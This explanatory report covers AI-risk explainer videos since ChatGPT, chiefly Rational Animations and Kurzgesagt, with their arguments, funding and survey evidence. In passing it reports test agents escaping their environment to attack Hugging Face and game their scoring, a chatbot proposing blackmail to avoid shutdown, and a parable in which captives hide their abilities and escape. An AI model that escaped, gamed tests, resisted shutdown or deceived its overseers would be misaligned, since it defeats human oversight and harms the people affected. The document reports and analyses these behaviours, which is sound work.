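# Animated and high-production AI risk videos since ChatGPT, and what they achieved

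## What the videos argue and why they multiplied after ChatGPT

AI risk explainers are online videos that teach a general audience why advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Some are animated, while others show a presenter in front of graphics or on location. The more expensive ones take a studio or crew weeks or months to make. Their number has grown since late 2022, and a few have drawn millions of views. The videos come from large science channels, studios that rely on philanthropic grants, and creators who accept sponsorships for particular videos or messages. Funders and sponsors generally want either to get more people working on the problem or to make the public aware of it.

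### The shared argument

Scripts differ in story and tone, but most of them follow the same four steps.

1. AI may come to exceed human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that machine ability has no ceiling at the human level, according to the summary in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). A superintelligence would be an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It could arrive quickly if AI systems took over the design of their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

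2. Its goals may not match ours. Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals down as rules. They train a neural network until it behaves as they want, and they cannot yet reliably read from its inner workings what it has learned to aim at. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Evan Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote in September 2026 that researchers had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, as reported in Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

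3. Most goals give a reason to seek power. A system cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off, and it can usually do the task better with more money or computing power. Staying in operation and gathering resources therefore help with almost any aim. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. It does not require the system to hate anyone.

4. A more capable system with other goals could take control. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to found modern AI, lists talking people into things, designing viruses and launching cyberattacks among the possible means. Existential risk covers human extinction, and also a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them.

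The conclusion depends on all four steps, which helps explain why informed people arrive at such different odds. Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, would give the conclusion a 24 percent chance. At 40 percent per step, that falls below 3 percent.

For years the third step rested mainly on thought experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mostly to learn how the test scored them and to game it. Nobody had asked for the attack, but it served a goal somebody had set, much as the third step predicts. The attack is weaker evidence for the fourth step, because the agents were seeking a test result,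 not lasting control. Hubinger himself says the risk from today's models is low.

Optimists mostly dispute the fourth step. They say that developers test and monitor the technology enough to prevent repeated catastrophes, and that people usually repair problems as they appear, as they did with the Y2K bug. They add that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) presents these replies along with a more cynical one: large AI companies may advertise the danger because regulation would keep out new competitors. That would be a reason to distrust the companies' motives, but it wouldn't refute any of the four steps.

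### Where experts disagree

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance of "doom" ranging from under 0.01 percent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to over 95 percent, from Yudkowsky, with Hinton at 10 to 20 percent. People on such lists often mean different things by "doom", which can be extinction or permanent disempowerment, and they rarely use the same time limit.

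*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) shows in more detail which steps of the argument experts reject, because several of its survey statements match those steps. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 answers. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

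| Step | Statement in the survey by Field | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human ability | Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| AI exceeds human ability | AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Goals may not match | Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| Power helps with most goals | Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
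| AI could take control | We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |

About 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least roughly a fifth must have held both views. The two are compatible, because people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves researchers' attention.

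Only 21 percent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract gives this as the share who "had heard of" it, which is too low; 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name.) The experts who knew such terms were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, explainer videos could reduce it, but the evidence is thin. The correlation for instrumental convergence is -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Worried people may also read more about what worries them, and the sample included fellows of an AI safety programme, who were bound to know the vocabulary. Field also gave each participant one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and found no statistically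 significant change in their opinions afterwards.

A newer and much larger survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Of the 1,580 researchers in the analysis, 1,489 answered one of three versions of a question about AI's worst outcomes, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Those who got the general version gave a median chance of 10 percent, and an average of 18.3 percent, that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median had been 5 percent a year earlier. That doubling probably overstates the change, because people answer such questions in round numbers and the median jumps from 5 to 10 once half of them say 10 or more.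 In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart had already found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of 10 percent or more, depending on the wording, compared with 51 percent in 2024.

Asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent of the same researchers chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. About a tenth of those invited had replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

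Extinction looks much less prominent when researchers describe their worries in their own words. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, and about 3 percent named existential risk. According to the breakdown in Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, more of them named malicious use (10.6 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) or hype (5.1 percent), and a further 4 percent named alignment and control. These results are compatible with those of AI Impacts, because a researcher may put the chance of disaster at 10 percent and still worry more about fraud and propaganda, which are certain to happen.

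*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post report in the Philadelphia Inquirer, states that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. It cites no survey, but the statement is plausible because it is limited to imminent danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives an expert panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progresses slowly and 1 percent if it progresses rapidly, and the chance by 2100 at 2 and 10 percent.

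Some prominent researchers now expect trouble much sooner. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". All three spoke in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, whereas the forecasting panel had answered before it. An explainer misrepresents the field if it presents extinction as the settled expectation or treats the worry as a fringe belief.

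### Before and after ChatGPT

Videos explaining AI risk existed before ChatGPT. Robert Miles, who had studied computer science at Nottingham, first spoke about AI safety on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, and then started his own channel. On the Machine Ethics Podcast's *51. AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*, he described himself as a science communicator or populariser and said his channel was aimed more at the general public than his other work. Some of his viewers later went to work in AI safety. The animation channel Rational Animations was also publishing before ChatGPT, on a wider range of subjects.

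These makers had to persuade viewers that very capable AI was worth thinking about at all. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, anyone could talk to such a system. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2059. In the survey a year later, that date was 2047. In May 2023 Hinton and many other scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Miles was back on Computerphile within days of the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model, to talk about his fear of an arms race between developers, according to Lethal Intelligence's *Curb your AI safety*.

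According to a Bloomberg article relayed by Insider.gr, people who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, and attention went to AI's economic effects. Videos kept multiplying during that time, so public interest alone does not explain their growth. Part of the reason is money. In 2025, for instance, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, opened a programme to fund creators.

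### From elite institutions to the public

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that the people they supported found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. By 2026 several safety groups were trying to reach a mass audience through creators. Miles and others had addressed the public years before, so the main change is in where donors and organisations put their effort.

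Jeffrey Ladish followed the same path. He left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control and writes for policymakers. A couple of years later he concluded that the field had plenty of such research but lacked people who could explain it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the British advocacy group ControlAI, describes a "massive awareness gap with the public". The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. These groups then gained allies as discontent with AI companies grew on both the left and the right, although the new allies do not necessarily expect extinction.

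Funders and makers give two purposes for video. One is to inform the public, and the other is field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of people working on the problem. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that now makes documentaries, has an obvious interest in field-building. A recruiting video can succeed with a small audience if a handful of capable viewers change career, and it may ask viewers to take a course. A video for the general public needs a large audience, and may ask viewers to write to a legislator. Many makers want both, and some have a looser aim. Hank Green, whose channel SciShow took a ControlAI sponsorship, says he wants to show his viewers a range of opinions, and that he leans towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill us.

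The campaign for public attention has critics with little else in common. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that money on both sides has polarised the field and weakened policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Even a sound warning could do this damage if policymakers came to treat AI safety as a partisan issue.

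### Views, watch time and average view duration

Makers and funders usually report success in views. A view is counted when somebody plays the video, however much of it they watch, and a person who comes back can add another. Watch time is the total time all viewers spent watching the video, and a viewer-minute is one minute watched by one person. Average view duration is watch time divided by views.

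Suppose a 20-minute documentary gets 1 million views, and the average view lasts 8 minutes. Its total watch time is 8 million viewer-minutes, and the average view covers 40 percent of the film. A one-minute clip with 3 million views averaging 30 seconds has three times the views but only 1.5 million viewer-minutes.

View counts also depend heavily on packaging. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped, so he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from the company's research paper. By his account, it then reached 10 million views.

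The same average watch time can also result from very different viewing patterns. An average of eight minutes on a twenty-minute video can mean that nearly everyone left around the eighth minute and hardly anyone heard the end of the argument, or that 40 percent watched to the end and the rest closed the video almost at once. Channel owners can distinguish these cases using a graph YouTube gives them, but the public sees only the view count, so outsiders depend on what makers choose to release.

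## Rational Animations: an animation studio funded by grants

Rational Animations started in February 2021 as a couple's project and grew into a studio of about 40 people, funded mostly by grants. Its founder goes by Writer, because he wrote the scripts. He presented the channel in *Introducing Rational Animations* (Writer, 2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers. He wanted to make high-quality animated videos about effective altruism and rationality, which in these circles means learning to reason and decide better. He hoped to take much of the material from LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI.

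The channel's early videos barely covered AI. They explained Bitcoin, the halo effect (people expect good-looking people to have other good qualities) and the planning fallacy (people underestimate how long their tasks will take). Writer did everything except the animation and graphics, including the narration. In April 2021 the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund gave the channel a grant, which he spent on the animator's equipment, six months of salary and a new narrator. He had also bought YouTube advertisements but found the results disappointing.

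He worried that if a large channel sent its viewers to LessWrong, one of the forums he admired, the site would soon resemble Reddit, so he promised to credit authors without urging viewers to join the site. He had no such rule about campaigning, and four years later a video the studio made with the advocacy group ControlAI ended by asking viewers to join a campaign.

### Worries about the style

Some readers of the announcement doubted that the channel would help its causes. One commenter praised the animation but wanted a more serious tone and less internet culture, so that the videos would look respectable. They also expected a channel with "rational" in its name to argue rigorously, and thought that *If You Want to Find Truth You Need to Step Into Cringe* didn't. Their deeper worry, quoted from 80,000 Hours co-founder Ben Todd, was that a message stays around for years once it has reached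 the public, so a bad one can harm everybody who tries again later. Another reader feared that the rationality community's enemies would become effective altruism's enemies too. A third thought the founder's old Minecraft videos, still on the channel, looked confusing or unprofessional.

Writer retitled his first two animated videos and said that the channel would stand on its own, without a close public link to either community. He was less willing to change its tone, replying that YouTube channels "shouldn't necessarily look professional, they just need to be good" and that making everything as boring as possible would kill the channel. One of the Minecraft videos showed a working artificial neuron he had built inside the game at 17, and it pained him that people might dismiss it because children play Minecraft. He still conceded that it might be wiser to make the channel look less quirky,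 or to keep it quirky and drop the rationality label.

Another commenter told him to stop treating the forum's downvotes as a verdict, arguing that votes were weak evidence and that he would learn more by showing scripts to people with good judgement, such as Robert Miles, and by watching his YouTube figures. Insiders did come round, and by 2025 two of the studio's AI videos had scored 100 points or more on LessWrong, according to Writer's list of posts there. But the original worry was about outsiders, whose opinions forum scores don't measure.

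### Output and audience

The subscriber figures suggest that the style has not kept a large audience away. The channel had 351,000 subscribers in April 2025, according to vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), and 470,000 in August 2026, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*, a rise of about a third in 16 months. OutlierKit also counts 34.2 million lifetime views, or about 290,000 per video. Short clips account for 27 percent of those views, which leaves about 25 million for full-length videos. The account dates from 2011, when the founder was a teenager, and in 2021 he said that most of his existing audience had come from his old videos. If those are still up, the total includes their views.

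Writer announced 18 full-length videos in posts between late September 2023 and July 2025, fewer than one a month. At least ten deal with AI, and the rest cover subjects such as global poverty, forecasting and uploading a human mind to a computer. In its own description, as reproduced by vidIQ, the studio particularly emphasizes AI safety and alignment.

Some of the AI videos animate existing stories, as the founder had planned from the start. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* and *That Alien Message* are both based on texts by Yudkowsky. Others explain technical ideas, such as specification gaming, in which an AI follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose, or mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is doing by examining its internals. *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* retells an episode from the history of one of OpenAI's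 language models.

The studio's writers change some source texts more than others. Arthur Frost, one of the writers, heavily reworked Yudkowsky's story for *That Alien Message*, and Yudkowsky reviewed the result. In October 2023 the studio offered a bounty for criticism of a screenplay about AI risk, much as the forum commenter had advised in 2021.

### Who paid

Rational Animations' largest known funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The other prominent funder is the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

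| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy (two grants) | $285,000 |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $400,000 (reported) |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 |
| February 2024 | Open Philanthropy | €2,740,000 (about $2,980,355), later reduced to €1,370,000 (about $1,495,355) |

Open Philanthropy gave the first two grants after a call for outreach projects that would enlarge the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks. It was already putting AI first a year before ChatGPT. The money was for animating "YouTube videos about AI and AI risk", though the studio could also spend it on videos about rationality, effective altruism and technologies that might transform society. Open Philanthropy stated the same purpose for the 2023 grant and again in 2024.

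Sources disagree about the size of the 2024 grant because it changed. Open Philanthropy first published €2,740,000 over two years, and its website still showed that figure in May 2024. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024), from the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, now lists exactly half that amount in euros and dates the change to January 2025. Good Ventures does not explain the cut, which removed a round $1,485,000 and left an unrounded $1,495,355. Those amounts would fit a grant planned as two yearly instalments, with the first converted to dollars at an actual exchange rate and the second, later dropped, at an estimated one.

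The studio's own total also suggests that the reduced amount is correct. For *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* (2025), an EA Forum post that compares channels by viewing time per dollar, Rational Animations confirmed that its grants added up to $4,395,132. The grants in the table come to $3,180,355 at the reduced amount, so other donors must have given about $1.2 million. At the original amount, they would come to $4,665,355, more than the studio reported receiving from all donors.

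Advertising brings in very little money. OutlierKit estimates the channel's revenue at $70 to $228 a month, and even if this automated estimate were ten times too low, ads would bring in less than $30,000 a year. The studio has spent closer to $1 million a year. In March 2024 it began offering outside clients paid services, from storyboards to finished films, as *Rational Animations offers animation production and writing services* announced.

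Animation explains much of the expense. vidIQ counted 46 videos in April 2025, which suggests the studio had released about 50 by that September, at a cost of roughly $90,000 each. One of the people behind the cost comparison said that Rational Animations spent more than all the other channels in it combined. That spending is the main reason it ranked only eighth.

### "What if AI just keeps getting smarter?"

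The studio released this video on 2 May 2025. Frost wrote the script with Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, adapting the main points of *The Compendium*, an online text on the risk of extinction from AI. ControlAI, which runs a wider campaign for public and political support for controls on AI, also supported the production and commented on several drafts. A sponsor therefore helped write both the argument and the closing appeal. The studio thanks ControlAI in the video and says that it had always cared about the subject.

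Frost and Miotti begin with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and ask why so many scientists, chief executives and world leaders "expect this". But the signatories only called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, which a person can do while thinking extinction unlikely.

The rest of the script follows a line on a chart of AI capability over time, starting with systems that exist. GPT-2 could answer short factual questions and do small sums in 2019, GPT-3.5 could tell stories and write simple software in 2022, and by 2025 AI models could pass PhD-level exams and write whole applications. This is the best-supported part of the video, though a sceptic could still object to the chart because general capability has no unit. Models clearly improved between 2019 and 2025, but whether they did so at a steady, rising or falling rate depends on how one spaces the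 achievements on the vertical axis, so the line's shape can't be used to predict future progress.

Frost and Miotti turn next to AGI, which they define as AI that can do whatever a human could do on a computer. They argue that today's systems already have the building blocks, since they can read a screen, send messages and use tools, and lack only the ability to combine them. To viewers who doubt that AI "really thinks", they reply that performance is what counts, because a chess program beats the world champion whether or not it understands chess. That reply works, but their answer to people who expect progress to stall is weaker. They point out that such predictions have kept failing, which is a good reason to distrust the next one but doesn't prove that no limit exists. Predictions of rapid success have failed too. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do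 any human work within twenty years.

They also appeal to "fundamental principles of computation", which suggest that a large enough model could perform any intellectual task that humans can. At most, this shows that such a model is possible. It doesn't show whether current training methods would produce one, or how much that would cost. Most of the experts in Field's survey did not agree that existing methods could produce AGI, although Field's definition of AGI was more demanding than the video's.

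In the video, progress accelerates after AGI. An AI that can do any computer-based job can also do AI research, so each generation could build a better one. AI was already contributing to its own development when the video came out, and the script presents what follows as a continuation of this, in which people hand over more of the work because the machines are faster and cheaper. The step from contribution to runaway growth is extrapolation. AI research takes experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips, electricity and time. If those run short, or if each improvement is harder to find than the last, automated researchers could speed up progress without causing runaway growth.

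Frost and Miotti give four reasons to think that superintelligence would follow AGI quickly. Software is easy to copy, and OpenAI was soon running huge numbers of copies of ChatGPT. AI systems already read and write much faster than people. An improvement to one copy can spread to all the others. And AI kept improving in areas where it reached human level more than five years ago, such as board games and face recognition. All four describe real advantages, but board games and face recognition are narrow tasks with clear scores. A program can practise chess against itself millions of times, while nobody can run a company that many times to see which decisions were right. Copies also need hardware, and they may all share the same blind spots.

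The script places "incomprehensible machine gods" at the top of the chart. No evidence about present systems extends to AI this capable, so the argument rests on physics. Smartphone memory is a million times less dense than DNA, and DNA is short of the physical limit, so technology has enormous room to improve. Frost and Miotti then claim that self-improvement would continue until no improvements remained. That does not follow, because a process can also stop when the next improvement would take more resources than it is worth. But the danger does not depend on AI getting that far, since an AI somewhat more capable than humanity would be enough if its goals conflicted with ours.

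The step on control covers whether they would conflict, and here the script returns to things people can check. AI assistants usually refuse to explain how to make a bomb, but users can get round the refusals. Researchers can read only parts of a model's reasoning and have no reliable way to find out everything it can do. The script extrapolates that these weaknesses will matter more once the systems are smarter than the people checking them. The extrapolation is modest, and Hubinger's admission that researchers have no plan yet for a superintelligence supports it. An optimist would answer that control methods will improve along with the systems, and that developers can learn from weaker models' failures.

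The script's last argument is about extinction, and it is the least developed. Frost and Miotti write that AIs would not need to hate people to wipe them out. They might merely find humans in the way of useful resources, as builders find an anthill on the site of a skyscraper. The script never explains why AIs would want those resources. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the third step of the shared argument, but the script goes straight from "we cannot make AI do what we want" to "AI will want what we have". A sceptic could also object that ants have survived the building of skyscrapers. The script's other comparison is stronger, because humans have driven many species extinct while pursuing something else.

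Frost and Miotti admit that they do not know when any of this would happen and that the future could go differently. But they call extinction the "default path" and conclude that the world should stop, or at least slow down, until its institutions and science can handle the danger. A viewer could accept that conclusion while rejecting the top half of the chart, since even a small chance of extinction may justify delay. How much delay it justifies also depends on the benefits AI would otherwise bring, which the video leaves out.

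### The same fear as a parable

*That Alien Message* (2024), adapted by Frost, is a story with no forecasts. The people of an Earth with far more Einsteins notice that the stars are flickering, one every 1.005 seconds. They realise that the flickers are digits that form a picture. Further pictures arrive ten years apart, and the scientists work out the physics of a five-dimensional universe from the first four. After a thousand years they understand that they are watching tentacled beings, not especially bright, who are trying to teach them the word "rock". Their own world is a simulation on the beings' computer.

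The aliens could switch it off at any time, so the humans hide how clever they are, learn to say "rock", and spend a million years planning their escape. Once the aliens connect them to their internet, the humans use email to trick them into making proteins that assemble into tiny machines. For the aliens, the planning takes barely three hours and the proteins take another three days.

Frost begins by calling the humans "they" and switches to "we" once they understand their situation. This puts the viewer in the AI's place, where deceiving the aliens outside seems like common sense. The humans act because they want to stay alive, not because they hate the aliens, so the parable supplies the reasoning that the ControlAI script leaves out. But it relies on the captives having a human wish to survive, and sceptics dispute, among other things, whether an AI would develop anything similar.

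The story also suits animation better than the chart does. In the directions, Frost asks for stars that brighten and dim in turn, someone wrapping the digits into rows of various lengths until a pattern appears, and a jittery line of static that smooths out. A presenter could tell viewers that clever people might decode such a message, but viewers would have to take it on trust. Animation lets them watch the noise become a picture, and can put them inside a world no camera could film. A capability chart needs much less, since a presenter could draw it with a marker pen and stop to say where the data end.

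Readers on the EA Forum argued about whether the parable misleads. One called it a fun story but a "really bad analogy for AI risk", arguing that the humans in it have a whole universe in which to compute and experiment, whereas an AI has only the hardware people give it. The story's numbers support this complaint. The humans live a million years in 167 minutes of alien time, about three billion times faster than their captors, and no one could infer such a speed difference from a chatbot that writes a page in under a minute. The same reader found it absurd that anyone could deduce how aliens reproduce from a video of them handling rocks.

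Another reader agreed that the analogy was poor but defended the story as a way to see why a very superhuman AI would be dangerous if its goals were wrong. That is a fair use of the story, which assumes the AI's superiority and shows what would follow. The first commenter's remaining objection is that the aliens meet a superior intelligence with no warning, whereas people will have dealt with many weaker AIs before they face a strong one, and some of those will misbehave in public. One example came nearly two years after the video's release, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

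## Kurzgesagt: a large science channel takes up superintelligence

Unlike Rational Animations, which had to find viewers for its AI videos, Kurzgesagt already had a large audience. The Munich animation studio, whose name is German for "in a nutshell", has explained science on YouTube since 2013, on subjects from rabies to supernovae. Its English channel had over 17 million subscribers in January 2022 (Mell-Taylor, 2022, *The Inescapable Neoliberal Bias Behind ‘Kurzgesagt — In a Nutshell'*) and more than 25 million by June 2026. The channel has 3.9 billion views, or roughly 11 million per video, including short clips. On 6 August 2024, Kurzgesagt released *A.I. ‐ Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024), a video of nearly 17 minutes about superintelligence.

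### From flatworms to a "god in a box"

In the transcript on the language-learning site VoiceTube, the narrator begins with evolution. Brains use so much energy that most animals get by with a narrow intelligence, good for a few tasks. Human ancestors slowly developed a general one, useful for many, and their descendants took control of the planet. The writers conclude that intelligence is power, so a machine that thinks better than people might take their place. The history only partly supports this conclusion, because by the narrator's own account people also rose by working in large groups and preserving what earlier generations had learned. A clever machine would have no society behind it, although an AI trained on most of the internet starts with much of what humanity has written down.

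The writers then rank AI on the same scale. They compare the first programs of the 1960s to flatworms, and the one that beat the world chess champion in 1997 to perhaps a bee. Machine learning later let programs learn skills with much less human help, and by 2018 one had taught itself chess in four hours and beaten the best specialised chess program. ChatGPT was far broader, but the writers still class it as narrow because it "doesn't understand what it's writing". That description dated quickly, as nine months later Frost and Miotti could point to AI models that passed PhD-level exams. Passing exams doesn't prove understanding, but it does make these models hard to call narrow.

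The next stage is AGI. Kurzgesagt argues that even an AGI of average human ability would disrupt civilisation, because it is software and its owners could copy it. The channel asks viewers to imagine a million copies doing science around the clock, each thinking ten times faster than a human. They would do as much thinking as 42 million scientists working 40 hours a week. The world has about 8 million scientists, so that is about five times the present total. The copies might cure cancer or find limitless energy, but somebody could also order them to engineer a virus that kills only people with green eyes.

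The video then discusses recursive self-improvement, which some experts fear would happen extremely fast. The narrator gives a range of months to decades and adds, "This is all speculative."

A superintelligence is at the top of the ladder, and people might seem as stupid as squirrels to it. The narrator calls it a "god in a box" that could make humanity rich and happy or end it. The happy outcome suits the channel, which describes its vision in *A little about us* as a "science-based, humanist and optimistic worldview".

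The film covers the first of the four steps in the shared argument for AI risk at length and presents the fourth as a possibility, but it almost skips the second and third. Kurzgesagt says that nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, and that humans have not been kind to less intelligent animals. That comparison is a reason for unease, but the film never explains why developers might fail to give an AI the goals they intend, or why an AI with harmless goals might still seek power. Kurzgesagt also doesn't ask anyone to slow down, which Rational Animations later did. The narrator ends by recommending a course on language models from Brilliant, an online learning company. In the video's description, Kurzgesagt offers a "Survival Kit for the Future" to anyone scared of an AI takeover.

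### What the sources support

Kurzgesagt publishes its sources line by line, with quotations, and for this film they include people who disagree with the script. The narrator says that most AI researchers expect human-level AGI this century, "maybe already in a few years". The main source for "this century" is a survey of 289 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2018. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. But they were forecasting when machines would collectively outdo the typical worker at over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, and many specialised programs could achieve that without a single AGI. The closest support for "a few years" is a 2023 economic model with an average date of 2041 and an earliest date of 2028.

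Kurzgesagt could have made a stronger case with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The channel also lists among its sources a 2020 paper by Ragnar Fjelland, who argues that AGI is impossible in principle, but the video doesn't mention his objection.

The claim about speed is weaker. The narrator says that systems like ChatGPT already think at least ten times faster than very skilled humans. Kurzgesagt cites no source for this figure, although the example of the million scientists depends on it. The narrator also says that people could copy an AGI endlessly if they had enough storage. The main obstacle to this scenario is the expense of running AI, which Kurzgesagt acknowledges only in its source document, citing an estimate that ChatGPT cost $694,444 a day in computing hardware in 2023.

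On self-improvement, the writers quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who describes a truly self-improving system as one that does not suffer diminishing returns. This definition does not show that anyone could build such a system.

The script lines in the source document differ from the recorded narration, probably because they come from an earlier draft. The recorded version is more cautious overall. In the written version, some researchers fear that self-improvement "may be inevitable and worse: incredibly fast". The narrator drops "inevitable", adds the remark about speculation, and leaves out a warning that AGI might reach human level suddenly. The recording is firmer on one point. The narrator says that progress "should speed up a lot" once AGI can do AI research, while the draft contains only a question about what would happen if an AGI improved itself.

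### Brilliant and Open Philanthropy

The description thanks Brilliant for sponsoring the video. Kurzgesagt mentions Open Philanthropy only in the source document, not in the video or its description, and calls it "a sponsor of kurzgesagt" without saying that it paid for this video.

Open Philanthropy paid Kurzgesagt under three contracts. It announced the first in *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* and the second in *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content*, and later added a third.

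| Date | Amount | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | €2,413,800 ($2,649,936) | Two years of videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-run future, and translations of existing videos |
| March 2022 | €2,658,344 (about $2,978,000) | Short videos for platforms like TikTok and YouTube Shorts, some of them on the same subjects |
| After March 2022 | €1,600,000 (about $1,700,000) | More videos on effective altruism and the long-run future |

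The contracts total about €6.7 million, or $7.3 million. Open Philanthropy previously valued the first one at $2,855,224. The amount in euros was the same, so only the exchange rate had changed.

Open Philanthropy's announcements do not mention AI, list individual videos or specify who has editorial control, so they do not establish that any of the money paid for *Humanity's Final Invention?*. If the first contract ran on schedule, it ended around December 2023, eight months before the film came out. The third contract is more likely to have funded it, because AI fits easily within that contract's subject, humanity's long-run future, and Open Philanthropy filed the contract under building a community to reduce global catastrophic risks.

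In 2022 Kurzgesagt released *The Last Human*, about the vast number of people who might live in the future. The film covers asteroids, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease as dangers, but a reader on the EA Forum complained that it ignored AI.

### Whether a funder can shape a channel without editing it

Critics accused Kurzgesagt of bias before its AI film came out. Mell-Taylor argued in January 2022 that the channel had a neoliberal slant, and that December a YouTube video claimed that billionaires had "basically bought off" Kurzgesagt.

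Kurzgesagt replied in January 2023 that it does all its own research and that every deal it signs rules out editorial influence by sponsors and donors. It said that from 2020 to 2022, 65 percent of its income came from viewers, through merchandise, crowdfunding and YouTube advertising, and 24 percent came from sponsorships and grants. The 24 percent average may understate how much Open Philanthropy's money mattered, because nearly two of the three years came before the first contract. For the AI film, Kurzgesagt repeated that Open Philanthropy "had no influence on the content and messages of this video".

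The funding came up again on X within a day of the film's release, when a user proposed a note calling Open Philanthropy a "heavily pro AI pause organization". Birdwatch Archive has a rating from one person who found the note helpful (*Birdwatch Note Rating*, 2024) and one from another who did not. The label fits poorly with Kurzgesagt's disclosure, which lists OpenAI among the organisations Open Philanthropy has supported.

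Kurzgesagt's denial addresses whether a funder edits its scripts, but not whether a funder influences its choice of topics. A contract for videos on effective altruism brings attention to that subject whoever writes the scripts, and viewers can't see which other subjects were dropped to make room. On its page for prospective partners, Kurzgesagt says it loves to work with "like-minded people who share our interest in relevant topics", so a sponsor may be paying for videos the channel wanted to make anyway. This is easy to believe for AI, because ChatGPT had been out for 20 months and any science channel had reason to cover it.

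Open Philanthropy could also have influenced the film indirectly, through the research it funds. Of the four works Kurzgesagt cites on self-improvement and the intelligence explosion, two come from organisations Open Philanthropy had funded, the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The three experts who commented on the script were Jonathan Richard Schwarz of Harvard, Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, and Robert Miles, who had warned about AI for years. The film could reflect its funder's view of the future even if nobody at Open Philanthropy read the script. Kurzgesagt labels the funded sources, so a careful reader can discount them.

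### From superintelligence to AI slop

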